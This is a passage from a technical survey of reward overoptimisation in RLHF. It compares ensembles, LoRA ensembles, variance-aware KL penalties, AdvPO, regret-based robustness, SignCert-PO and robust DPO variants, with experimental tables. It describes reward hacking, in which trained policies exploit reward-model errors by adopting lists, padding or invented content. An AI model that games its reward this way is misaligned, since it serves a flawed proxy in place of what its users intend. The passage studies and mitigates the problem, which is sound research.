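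The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it probably shares some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a prompted PaLM-2 model as a judge. Its judgments also favoured ensembles over single models, but they showed more overoptimisation in the PPO runs.

### Errors that every model shares

A simple model explains why ensembles can only do so much. Suppose each reward model's score is the true reward plus a shared error b and an error e_i of its own:

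r_i = true reward + b + e_i

Averaging shrinks the individual errors but doesn't change the shared error b. If shared and individual errors each account for half of a single model's error variance, averaging five models removes 40% of that variance and averaging a thousand removes just under 50%. The variance of the scores, v, can't be used to detect b either, because b cancels when we subtract the mean, so v depends only on the individual errors. All three rules, and the general formula behind them, give a reward that is too high by the full amount b, plus whatever the individual errors contribute.

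Eisenstein and colleagues found five shared errors by looking for ways the trained policies had drifted far from the preference data. On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so annotators had shown no clear preference for them. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. On the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easier to avoid factual errors. Policies trained on ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds showed the same changes as policies trained on individual members.

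Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If so, disagreement between the models is least reliable as a measure of uncertainty on the unfamiliar responses that optimisation tends to reach.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts how Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement among reward models to choose which comparisons to label next. This worked no better than choosing at random, because disagreement was only weakly related to actual error. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to starting all their reward models from the same language model.

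### What cheaper ensembles give up

Five reward models need about five times the memory of one, and PPO has to run all of them on every response. Using different pretraining seeds takes far more compute, because each seed requires training a language model from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, but few developers could repeat that pretraining with a large modern model.

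*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares ensemble designs that use fewer parameters than separate reward models. A reward model consists of a large network with M parameters and a small output layer with L parameters, so k separate models need k(M + L) parameters. An ensemble whose members share the network but have their own output layers needs M + kL. The five-head model in the previous section is an ensemble of this kind.

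A middle option gives each member a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to the shared network. An adapter represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. If each adapter has A parameters, the total is M + kL + kA.

Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles of three reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles that used adapters matched ensembles of separate models, and both did better than shared networks with separate output layers. In PPO, the adapter ensembles did best, but memory limits prevented a test of separate models. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the adapter ensemble scored 4.35 and the ensemble with separate output layers scored 4.20, each with an error of about 0.1.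 Averaging the rewards worked about as well as a cautious rule that subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same in most of their comparisons.

The adapters' advantage may come partly from the training data. Their shared network learned first from a noisier dataset, and the adapters and output layers then learned from human preferences alone. The other ensembles used both datasets without this final stage.

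Adapters also do not guarantee useful disagreement. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that adapters with different random starting weights gave poor estimates of uncertainty, probably because they were too similar. The paper's method places the adapters' weights side by side in one matrix and rewards a high nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) during training. This encourages the adapters to differ, because identical adapters would add no new directions to the matrix. But adapters with different weights can still make the same mistakes, particularly when those mistakes come from the network they share.

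### Weighting the KL penalty by the variance

The rules so far lower the reward of a disputed response wherever it appears. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and use the variance to set the strength of the KL penalty for each response:

r − v · log(π / π_ref)

This penalty applies to uncertainty only where the policy departs from the reference policy. In the four-model example, the suspect response keeps its full mean score of 1.5 if its probability has not changed. If the policy has doubled its probability, the penalty is 6.75 × log 2, or 4.7 points, and the score falls to −3.2. The safe response has no variance, so it is never penalized. If the policy writes a disputed response less often than the reference policy did, the penalty becomes a bonus that pulls its probability back up. A cautious policy therefore stays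 near the reference policy, whereas under the variance penalty on the reward it would avoid disputed responses altogether.

Banerjee and colleagues give a guarantee for a simplified version that replaces the KL divergence with squared changes in probability. They assume that each reward estimate is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and known variance. They compare two policies that each maximise the noisy reward within a fixed distance of the reference policy. For the variance-aware policy, changes in the probability of a response count more towards that distance when its reward estimate is more uncertain. Under these assumptions, the variance-aware policy is at least as likely as the ordinary one to improve on the reference policy.

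The published proof omits the constraint that probabilities must add up to 1. Its formulas give a chance of failure below 50% even when every response has the same true reward, in which case no policy can improve on the reference. Adding the constraint changes the formulas but preserves the inequality, as long as no probability reaches zero. With only two responses, the method has no advantage because both policies can only move probability between the two, and they move it in the same direction.

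The assumption that the noise is independent with mean zero matters more, since it rules out shared errors. The guarantee also covers only the risk of doing worse than the reference policy, not average quality. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may achieve higher reward when the reward estimates are accurate.

In a simulated example with three responses, the worst response also has the noisiest reward estimate. Ordinary training did worse than the reference policy in 39% of 1,000 simulated draws, while variance-aware training did worse in about 0.15%. This setup favors variance-aware training. If the best response had the noisiest estimate, variance-aware training would give up real improvement.

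The main experiments compared ordinary PPO with variance-aware PPO, training 80 policies with each method for seven combinations of language model and reward source. In one combination, GPT-2 learned from an ensemble of ten reward models, and a larger reward model measured the true reward. The average true reward was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with variance-aware PPO, a difference that chance could easily explain. But 29% of the ordinary policies did worse than the reference policy, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. In the other six combinations, the averages were also about equal and fewer variance-aware policies did worse than the reference policy, although the reduction was sometimes small, such as from 48% to 41%.

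Those six combinations are weaker evidence about reward errors. Banerjee and colleagues asked large language models for a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value. They used a random number from the range as the reward in training and treated the midpoint as the true reward. The errors were therefore random with mean zero by design, as the theory assumes. A wide range was also meant to represent people's disagreement about taste, which differs from a reward model's uncertainty about an unfamiliar response.

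The lower risk may also come from a stronger KL penalty overall. Ordinary PPO used a coefficient of 1 in these experiments. A range of 20 points has a variance of 33, so the penalty on a response with that range was 33 times as strong. Policies that stay close to the reference policy will differ less from one another whether or not the penalty targets the right responses.

Banerjee and colleagues found that the advantage of variance-aware policies shrank when they narrowed the permitted range of scores. With scores from 1 to 100, the variance of average reward was 4.5 times as high across ordinary policies as across variance-aware ones, but only 1.8 times as high with scores from 1 to 10. They attribute the change to the smaller differences in uncertainty between responses. But a narrower range also makes the variances smaller, which weakens the whole penalty and could also explain the result.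 Running ordinary PPO with β set to the average variance would separate the two explanations.

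## Can the same protection be had with less caution?

Worst-case training evaluates a policy using the reward function in the uncertainty set that gives it the lowest reward. Some of the resulting caution has no bearing on which policy to choose. If that reward function takes 5 points off every response, every policy loses 5 points and the best one stays best. Three recent methods still use the worst case, but apply it to a narrower quantity. AdvPO applies it only to the policy's lead over some reference responses, regret-based robustness to the gap between the policy and its best rival, and SignCert-PO to whether a response is judged better or worse than average.

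### A lead over reference responses

Ensembles take extra memory and computing time, so Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for an uncertainty estimate that needs only one reward model. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called features. Its last step, the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give the reward, r = w · f. They argue that the features generalise well because they come from pre-training on a vast amount of text. The weights are the more likely source of error because they are learned only from the preference data.

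The method summarises the reward model's training data in a matrix M, the sum of f·fᵀ over all the responses plus a small constant on the diagonal. The uncertainty set contains every head w + u for which uᵀMu ≤ δ², so it allows larger errors in the weights of features that had smaller values in the data. Suppose two features are uncorrelated, and their squared values add up to 100 and 1. With δ = 1, the first weight could be wrong by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 1.

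AdvPO (adversarial policy optimisation) trains the policy to maximise this quantity, where the opponent picks u:

lowest value over u of E_π[(w + u) · f] − E_good[(w + u) · f] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E_good is an average over the reference responses, which can be good answers from annotators or simply samples from the supervised model. Let g be the policy's average features minus the average features of the reference responses. The opponent can change only the term u · g, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its lowest possible value is −δ · √(gᵀM⁻¹g). The objective becomes:

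E_π[r] − E_good[r] − δ · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The new penalty is zero when the policy's average features match those of the reference responses. It grows as the two diverge, and unlike the KL penalty, it grows faster in directions that the preference data cover poorly.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this objective is less conservative than subtracting a separate uncertainty penalty from each response, as the variance penalty on an ensemble does. This follows from the formula because the length of an average vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors. Suppose M is the identity matrix, δ is 1, and the reference responses have average features (2, 0). The policy writes two responses equally often, with features (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their average is (3, 0), so g is (1, 0) and AdvPO subtracts 1. Each response is 4.1 away from the reference average, so a separate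 penalty on each response would subtract 4.1.

The smaller penalty is justified here if only the head can be wrong. An error in the second weight would overrate one response and underrate the other by the same amount, so the policy's average reward would still be right. If training then shifted all the probability to the first response, AdvPO's penalty would rise to 4.1 too. The argument against per-response penalties is therefore that they penalize the policy for errors that cancel out.

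Not all reward errors cancel. If the features are misleading, for example because they are the same for a real and an invented citation, no change to the head can correct the score, and the penalty may not reflect the problem at all. A reward model can also overrate (3, 4) on one prompt and (3, −4) on another, which no single head error could do. The policy could then write the overrated response to each prompt while its average features barely changed. The earlier examples with a whole-policy minimum had the same weakness.

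The theory behind the uncertainty set assumes an infinitely wide network with a well-behaved kernel, and the resulting error bound includes an unknown constant that AdvPO does not account for. M is also computed from the features of each response, but Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between the two responses in a pair. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the comparisons contain no information about the weight on formality, yet M implies that the weight is well known. AdvPO would then penalize a policy very little for becoming much more formal.

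The reference responses protect against excess caution only if they are reasonably good. For Zhang and colleagues, this means that the responses' average true reward is positive. This condition is hard to check directly because comparisons between responses do not determine the reward's zero point.

AdvPO was tested on the Anthropic HH dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). In the reported results, its uncertainty estimate tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward as PPO went on in a synthetic setup with a known gold reward, and AdvPO did better than plain PPO and earlier uncertainty-based methods in human-assisted evaluations. The human-assisted evaluations are welcome evidence because most work in this area relies on a second reward model as the judge.

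### From worst-case reward to worst-case regret

For a given reward function, regret is the best policy's reward minus the chosen policy's reward. In Wang and colleagues' method, the opponent picks the reward function that makes this gap largest. Lowering every reward equally no longer helps the opponent, because the best policy loses as much as the chosen one.

Because different users may want different things, the uncertainty set contains distributions over reward functions. It includes every distribution within Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward, where the distance measures how far rewards have to move to turn one distribution into another. A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward of each response, so the set reduces to one error per response, with the absolute errors for a prompt adding up to at most δ. Standard DRO, referred to below as value robustness,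 uses the same set.

The solution for one prompt takes a few steps. Let p_i be the policy's probability of writing response i and r_i the response's nominal reward, with response 1 the highest. Suppose the best rival policy always writes response i. Raising the reward of i by one point increases the regret by 1 − p_i, because the policy also collects its share p_i. Lowering another response j by one point increases it by p_j, which is never more than 1 − p_i. The opponent therefore spends all of δ on raising the reward of one rival response:

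worst-case regret = δ + max over i of (r_i − δ · p_i) − Σ p_j · r_j

Let t be the maximum in the middle. Every response with a reward above t needs a probability of at least (r_i − t)/δ, and any remaining probability should go to response 1. Lowering t by one unit reduces regret by one unit, but it also moves probability from response 1 to the other responses above t, which reduces nominal reward by Σ(r_1 − r_i)/δ, summed over those responses. The best policy uses the value of t at which this loss starts to exceed 1, or at which the minimum probabilities sum to 1 if that happens first.

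If the rewards are 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ = 1, the first two responses need probabilities of 2 − t and 1.5 − t, which add up to 1 at t = 1.25. Lowering t this far loses only 0.5 per unit, so it is worthwhile. The resulting probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

| Policy | Probabilities | Nominal reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
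| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.875 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| Highest worst-case reward | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The regret-based policy gives up half as much nominal reward as the value-robust one. It also takes into account the reward gap between the top two responses. If the second response's reward fell from 1.5 to 1.1, the regret-based policy would produce that response only 5% of the time, while the value-robust policy would still split evenly between the two.

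Regret-based training can reduce caution too far. Suppose one response scores 2 and ten others score 1.5, again with δ = 1. Hedging against one of the ten doesn't help unless the policy hedges against all of them, which gives up 5 units of nominal reward for every unit of regret saved. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret therefore always writes the top response, as if the reward had no errors, whereas the value-robust policy spreads its probability over all eleven. A language model usually has many nearly equal responses to choose from, so regret-based training offers protection only if δ grows with their number. Wang and colleagues do scale δ this way when they turn the theory into an algorithm.

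### When the reward model ranks responses correctly

The main theorem in favour of regret concerns a reward model that gets the order of responses right but not the sizes of the gaps. It assumes that the nominal rewards for a prompt are all different and that the true reward is an increasing function of the nominal reward. The regret-based policy then has at least as high a true reward as the value-robust policy at the same δ. The proof shows that, for every k, the regret-based policy gives the top k responses at least as much total probability as the value-robust policy does. Because the order is right, moving probability towards the top cannot lower the true reward.

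The theorem gives a reason to prefer regret robustness to value robustness, but not to ordinary training. If the reward model ranks responses correctly, the response with the highest nominal reward is also truly the best, so the policy that maximises nominal reward does better than both robust policies. Overoptimisation requires ranking errors, and the theorem assumes there are none.

A ranking error can reverse the comparison. In the bread example, the made-up response C has a nominal reward of 3, the short correct response A has 2 and the rambling response B has 1. With δ = 2 and no KL penalty, the regret-based policy writes C 75% of the time and A 25%, while the value-robust policy writes each half the time. The regret-based policy has a true reward of 0.5 and the value-robust policy has 1, both much lower than the reference policy's 1.48. The regret-based policy does worse because it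 follows the wrong ranking more closely.

Wang and colleagues' second argument allows for ranking errors, provided the true reward lies in the uncertainty set. They bound how far each method can fall short of the best policy within a limited distance of the starting point. The bound for value robustness depends on how heavily that best policy relies on responses that the preference data cover poorly, while the bound for regret depends on how much it differs from other policies that could plausibly be best. The regret bound can be much tighter if these policies share most of their responses, but it can be looser if they have little in common. Comparing upper bounds also does not show which method does better in practice.

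### Turning regret into a reward bonus

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues use the formula's gradient instead. Following the gradient means adding a bonus of δ to the response with the largest r_i − δ · p_i. The "hard" version does this literally, giving the whole bonus to one response in each sampled group. A soft version spreads the bonus over the group, with larger shares for responses with high scores and low probabilities. The rest of the training procedure is GRPO.

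A bonus for rare, high-scoring responses can be the opposite of pessimism. At the start of the bread example, C gets the bonus because it has the highest score and the policy writes it only 2% of the time. The bonus moves to A only once the policy writes C often. The method discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one response, but it does not check whether a high score is correct.

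The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, on prompts from the Anthropic HH data. The proxy reward model had about 184 million parameters, and a larger model of a related type served as the gold reward model. They fine-tuned the proxy on 20,000 pairs labeled by the gold model, after which the two agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. They ran each method for 300 updates with five random seeds. The next table gives each method's highest gold reward, measured as the improvement over the starting policy, and the proxy reward and KL divergence at the same point.

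| Method, from highest to lowest peak | Peak gold reward | KL at peak | Proxy reward at peak | Gold minus proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 32.47 | 2.53 | −1.10 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.82 | 2.80 | −1.53 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.23 | 2.35 | −1.15 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 29.09 | 2.42 | −1.25 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 36.19 | 2.66 | −1.67 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 42.15 | 2.83 | −1.88 |
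| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33.34 | 2.55 | −1.61 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 44.73 | 2.90 | −2.03 |
| Standard DRO (value robustness) | 0.79 | 33.26 | 2.55 | −1.76 |

(BSPO penalises responses without support in the reward model's data. InfoRM, as used here, lowers the reward of responses whose compressed representation is unusual.)

The best regret-based version beat GRPO by 0.16 points of gold reward and standard DRO by 0.64. It peaked at nearly the same KL as standard DRO, so a difference in drift does not explain the gap between those two. This is good evidence that the choice between value and regret matters.

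The lead over GRPO is less certain. The hard version, which follows the one-prompt theory most closely, did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO. The gain came from combining the soft bonus with a δ that grows during training. Wang and colleagues chose these settings from a grid and used the gold model for tuning, but they describe no similar search for the other methods. Standard DRO ran with a fixed δ. The table also omits the spread across the five seeds, although the paper plots it on the training curves.

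Every run used a KL coefficient of zero, so the experiment shows that regret-based training beats PPO and GRPO when they lack their usual protection, but not whether it would still beat them if they had a well-chosen KL penalty. The ensembles were also at a disadvantage, because their five members came from small language models rather than from the proxy model that the other methods used.

### Can a small change to the reward model flip the verdict?

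Ono and colleagues focus on the sign of a response's advantage, which determines whether GRPO makes the response more or less likely. They argue that reward hacking often happens because the reward model gets this sign wrong, so training reinforces a bad response instead of suppressing it. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how easily each sign could flip and reduces the influence of responses whose sign could easily flip.

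They use Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The advantage A of a response is then its reward minus the group's mean reward. With the reward written as w · f plus a constant, the constant cancels and A = w · (f − f̄), where f̄ is the group's average feature list. If the head changes from w to w + u, the advantage changes by u · (f − f̄). For any u no longer than δ, this change is at most δ times the length of f − f̄, which is the response's feature deviation. The sign can therefore flip only once δ reaches:

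radius = |A| / feature deviation

The opponent now picks a head for each response separately, and pushes that response's advantage towards zero or past it. Training uses the result, which equals the original advantage multiplied by a weight:

weight = 1 − δ / radius = 1 − δ · feature deviation / |A|

With an advantage of 0.5, a feature deviation of 2 and δ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 and the weight is 0.6, so training uses an advantage of 0.3. If the feature deviation is 10 instead, the radius is 0.05 and the weight is −1. The advantage becomes −0.5, so training suppresses a response that the reward model scored above average.

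The weight can become negative because Ono and colleagues do not clip it at zero. A negative weight reverses the training update, including for low-scoring responses. With an advantage of −0.5 and a feature deviation of 10, for example, training reinforces a below-average response because it is unusual. A pessimistic method would lower the reward of an uncertain response, whereas SignCert-PO sometimes raises it. At the setting that worked best with the smallest policy, 40% of the responses in each batch had a negative weight.

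The method uses only the reward model's head and the features it already computes, so it does not need the preference data that AdvPO uses to build M. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, a training step took 7.47 seconds, compared with 7.54 for Dr.GRPO and 10.93 for AdvPO.

### One opponent or many?

Ono and colleagues object that using a single adversary for all responses, as AdvPO does, causes uniform pessimism. They show that if the reward head can move by δ in any direction, a policy's worst-case reward is its nominal reward minus δ times the length of its average features. This penalty pushes all responses in the same direction, so in their view a response with a secure ranking is penalized as much as one whose ranking could easily flip.

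The penalty varies between responses. It is δ times the component of a response's features along the policy's average features, and the update in the paper's toy experiment has this form. If the policy's average features are (3, 0), the penalty is 3δ for a response at (3, 4) and δ for one at (1, 0). A fairer objection is that the penalty doesn't depend on a response's features in any other direction. Responses at (3, 4) and (3, 0) get the same penalty, although only the first is exposed to errors in the second weight. The lemma also leaves out AdvPO's reference responses and its matrix M, both of which change the direction of the penalty.

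In the toy experiment, the policy chooses among eight responses, two of which have the highest proxy rewards but negative true advantages. Under plain training, the policy learned to choose those two. A shared-opponent penalty only partly prevented this, even at the best of 20 strengths, while SignCert-PO reached the highest true reward. The proxy gives the misleading features a weight of 0.4 and the reliable ones a weight of 1, which makes the two bad responses easier to single out.

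There is also a technical reason for using separate opponents. The advantages in a group sum to zero whatever the head is, so an opponent who attacks their sum can't change anything. But separate opponents are harsher than a shared one, as Ono and colleagues acknowledge. Each response faces its own worst head, and no single reward model could be wrong in all of these ways at once. Zhang and colleagues call per-response penalties too pessimistic for this reason. The two papers reach opposite conclusions, and an experiment is needed to decide between them.

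### What the win rates support

Ono and colleagues compared both approaches on TL;DR summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. For each policy, they trained a reward model of the same size on labels from a gold model. The table gives the percentage of the trained policies' responses that the gold model preferred to a reference answer. The ensemble combines three smaller reward models and penalizes disagreement between them.

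| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
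| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns. The exception is summarisation with Qwen 1.5B, where BSPO leads by 12 points and even Dr.GRPO is slightly ahead. Two of the five wins are clear, those with Pythia 1B and with Qwen 1.5B on instructions. With Qwen 3B, it leads the runner-up by about 1 point on summaries and 2 on instructions, which is within the variation between seeds. Several of the competing results come from a single seed.

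AdvPO beat the ensemble in four of the six settings, which gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' argument against per-response penalties. But it did worse than plain Dr.GRPO on summaries with Qwen 1.5B. Ono and colleagues reimplemented AdvPO and BSPO because they found no public code, and methods often perform worse when reimplemented by researchers proposing a competing method.

Most of the largest gain in the table comes from Dr.GRPO deteriorating after its peak. With Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8% but finished at 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. SignCert-PO therefore leads by 39 points at the end of training, but by about 6 points if both runs stop at their best. DPO, which needs no separate reward model, peaked at 52.3%. SignCert-PO still has the highest peak of the three, and the developer doesn't have to find the right moment to stop training.

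SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With the penalty's weight β at 0.001, gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO. With β at 0.005 or 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO at the same β.

Other checks on the same task support the ranking of the methods. SignCert-PO still beat Dr.GRPO with groups of 4, 8 and 16 responses. It also did so when two other language models judged the summaries, although its win rate ranged from 43.7% to 78.5% depending on the judge. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, it led by only 1.7 points (89.0% against 87.3%), with one seed per method.

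### Why SignCert-PO works, and when it should fail

Some measurements fit the explanation that wrong signs cause the damage. During Dr.GRPO training with Pythia 1B, the proxy and gold models increasingly disagreed about the sign of the advantage. The proxy's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses fell towards chance (50%), but stayed at around 60% under SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues also report higher accuracy at equal KL, so the method does more than keep the policy close to its starting point.

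The radius may matter less than the theory suggests. When the researchers sorted responses by weight, the size of the advantage varied strongly between the groups, but the feature deviation hardly varied. They then tested a version that uses only the size of the advantage, so it needs no theory of which features the reward model understands. It reached 54.3% with Pythia 1B, compared with 21.0% for Dr.GRPO and 60.0% for the full method. About 85% of the full method's improvement over Dr.GRPO therefore came from giving less weight to responses that scored close to the group's average.

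"Certified" is also too strong a word, because the radius covers changes to the head alone, while the researchers trained the whole reward model. They prove that, to a first approximation, a change to all the parameters can flip a sign at least as easily as a change to the head. The head radius is therefore too large to serve as a guarantee for the whole model, though it may still rank responses usefully. When the researchers added random noise to the whole reward model, the rank correlation between a response's radius and how often its sign stayed the same was 0.72.

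Random noise is a mild test, because real reward models make systematic mistakes, which SignCert-PO can miss. Since A is w · (f − f̄), the radius equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and f − f̄. It is largest for a response that differs from the others in exactly the direction that the head rewards. If the reward model has learned from biased labels that longer answers are better, a response that is merely longer could have a large radius and keep nearly its full weight. SignCert-PO assumes that false advantages are fragile, but a bias throughout the preference data can produce a very stable one.

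The method also treats errors in size as harmless as long as the sign is right. Ono and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail within a group. If the reward model overrates one response by 8 points in a group of eight, the group's mean rises by 1 point, and any other response that was above average by less than 1 point now has a negative advantage instead of a positive one.

One existing method corrects the reward model's errors instead of tolerating them, by retraining the reward model as the policy changes so that it stays accurate on the policy's current responses. With Pythia 1B, adding this retraining to Dr.GRPO raised its final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, close to the 60.0% of SignCert-PO. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. The results with retraining come from one seed, so the differences between 57.6%, 60.0% and 62.3% may be noise.

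## How is the balance struck when there is no separate reward model?

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, so there is no separate reward score to penalise and no ensemble of reward models whose disagreement could signal an error. Robust versions of DPO instead account for uncertainty in the labels, in the mix of comparisons, or in the reward implied by the policy's probabilities.

Without a separate reward model, the drop in nominal performance from adding robustness must also be measured differently. The closest thing to a nominal objective is the ordinary DPO loss on the training data, so the drop is how much worse a robust version does than plain DPO on clean data from the same source. Papers often report the benefit under noise or shift more carefully than this drop.

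### The DPO loss and one wrong label

Solving the exact solution of the KL objective for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, which leaves the margin:

m = β · [log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))]

Putting this margin into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss, which is −log σ(m) if the annotator chose A and −log σ(−m) if the annotator chose B.

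*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this loss as imposing the KL constraint implicitly, through the reference policy. The constraint is weaker than this description suggests. Suppose response A's true reward is one point higher than response B's, so 27% of annotators would still choose B, and the dataset contains a single label, for B. As the margin in favour of B grows from 0 to 1, 3 and 5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, 0.05 and 0.007. The loss keeps falling however large the margin gets, so minimizing it pushes the margin towards infinity in favour of the worse response.

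Raising β reduces how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin, but it does not cap the margin. With β at 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the odds of B against A to rise by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion, but making each token of a 200-token response 16% more likely is enough.

A reward model trained on a single label has the same weakness, but the KL penalty limits how far its scores then move the policy. In DPO, fitting the label itself moves the policy. Early stopping and the influence of other comparisons limit the damage in practice. Rafailov and colleagues asked how overoptimisation would appear in DPO, and whether a slight fall in performance in one of their experiments was an example.

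Many labels on the same pair would solve the problem. If a share q of them favour A, the average loss is:

q · [−log σ(m)] + (1 − q) · [−log σ(−m)]

The best margin is then log(q / (1 − q)), which is about 1 when q is 0.73, as it should be.

### Wrong or uncertain labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that robustness should target the labels alone. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses, so they can improve that part of the data by collecting more. Collecting more data does not remove an AI judge's errors or human annotators' inconsistency. If training also guards against worst-case changes to the prompts and responses, it may sacrifice quality to protect against cases that almost never occur.

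Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate of q for each pair. This can come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to an AI judge, or the scores of an existing reward model. The opponent may replace q with any probability p that satisfies:

(p − q)² ≤ δ · q(1 − q)

This limits the chi-squared divergence between p and q. (The chi-squared penalty discussed earlier applies to the policy's drift instead.) The opponent always moves p against the policy's current preference. If the policy favours A, the worst p is q − s, where s = √(δ · q(1 − q)), or 0 if q − s is negative. Because the losses for the two possible labels differ by exactly m, the robust loss for a pair on which the policy favours A is:

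q · [−log σ(m)] + (1 − q) · [−log σ(−m)] + min(q, s) · m

The first two terms are ordinary DPO, and the last penalises confidence. If the policy favours B, the penalty is min(1 − q, s) times the size of the margin. Training needs no search for the worst case, so it takes almost no extra computation.

Setting the slope to zero shows what the penalty does to a single pair. If q − s is above one half, the best margin is log((q − s) / (1 − q + s)). If q lies within s of one half, the best margin is exactly 0. With δ = 0.1:

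| Share of labels for A (q) | s | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 0 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

DPO-PRO ignores the ambiguous pair. It lowers the margin, which is what moves the policy, by 0.63 at q = 0.73 and by 1.45 at q = 0.99. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the penalty fades as q approaches 0 or 1, which lets the policy be confident where the labels are clear. This is true of s, but not of the effect on the margin.

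At q = 1, DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO and gives no extra protection, so the single wrong label from the earlier example would do just as much harm. Many human datasets have only one label per pair, and Kim and colleagues suggest replacing such a label with a softer value. Setting q to 0.9 limits the margin to 2.2 even without DPO-PRO, and DPO-PRO with δ = 0.1 lowers it further to 1.4. The method also gives little protection against a judge that is consistently wrong. If an AI judge picks a padded answer 95% of the time, DPO-PRO still learns a margin of 2 in favour of the padded answer.

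Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, handle single labels directly. The part of their method that deals with labels lets an opponent flip up to a fraction δ of each label's probability. With m now the margin in favour of the labelled winner, the loss is:

−log σ(m) + δ · max(m, 0)

With δ = 0.1, the loss for the single wrong label is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.41 at 1, 0.33 at 2.2 and 0.51 at 5. The loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − δ) / δ), or 2.2, instead of at infinity. The same limit on the margin applies to correct labels, so the policy also learns less from a response that everyone would prefer.

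For positive margins, this loss is identical to smoothing the label to 1 − δ. Where the policy disagrees with the label, the loss pushes it toward the label more strongly than smoothing would. At a margin of −2, its slope is 0.88, compared with 0.78 for smoothing. The pairs where the policy and label disagree are also those where the label is most likely to be wrong, at least once the policy is fairly good.

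### What label robustness costs on clean data

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by fine-tuning Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. The reward model Eurus supplied the clean preference probabilities. To add noise, the researchers flipped these with a probability of 30% or 60%. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat the dataset's preferred response, first as judged by Eurus and then by GPT-4o-mini. DrDPO is an earlier robust version of DPO for noisy comparisons.

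| Method | Eurus, clean | Eurus, 30% | Eurus, 60% | GPT-4o-mini, clean | GPT-4o-mini, 30% | GPT-4o-mini, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| DrDPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
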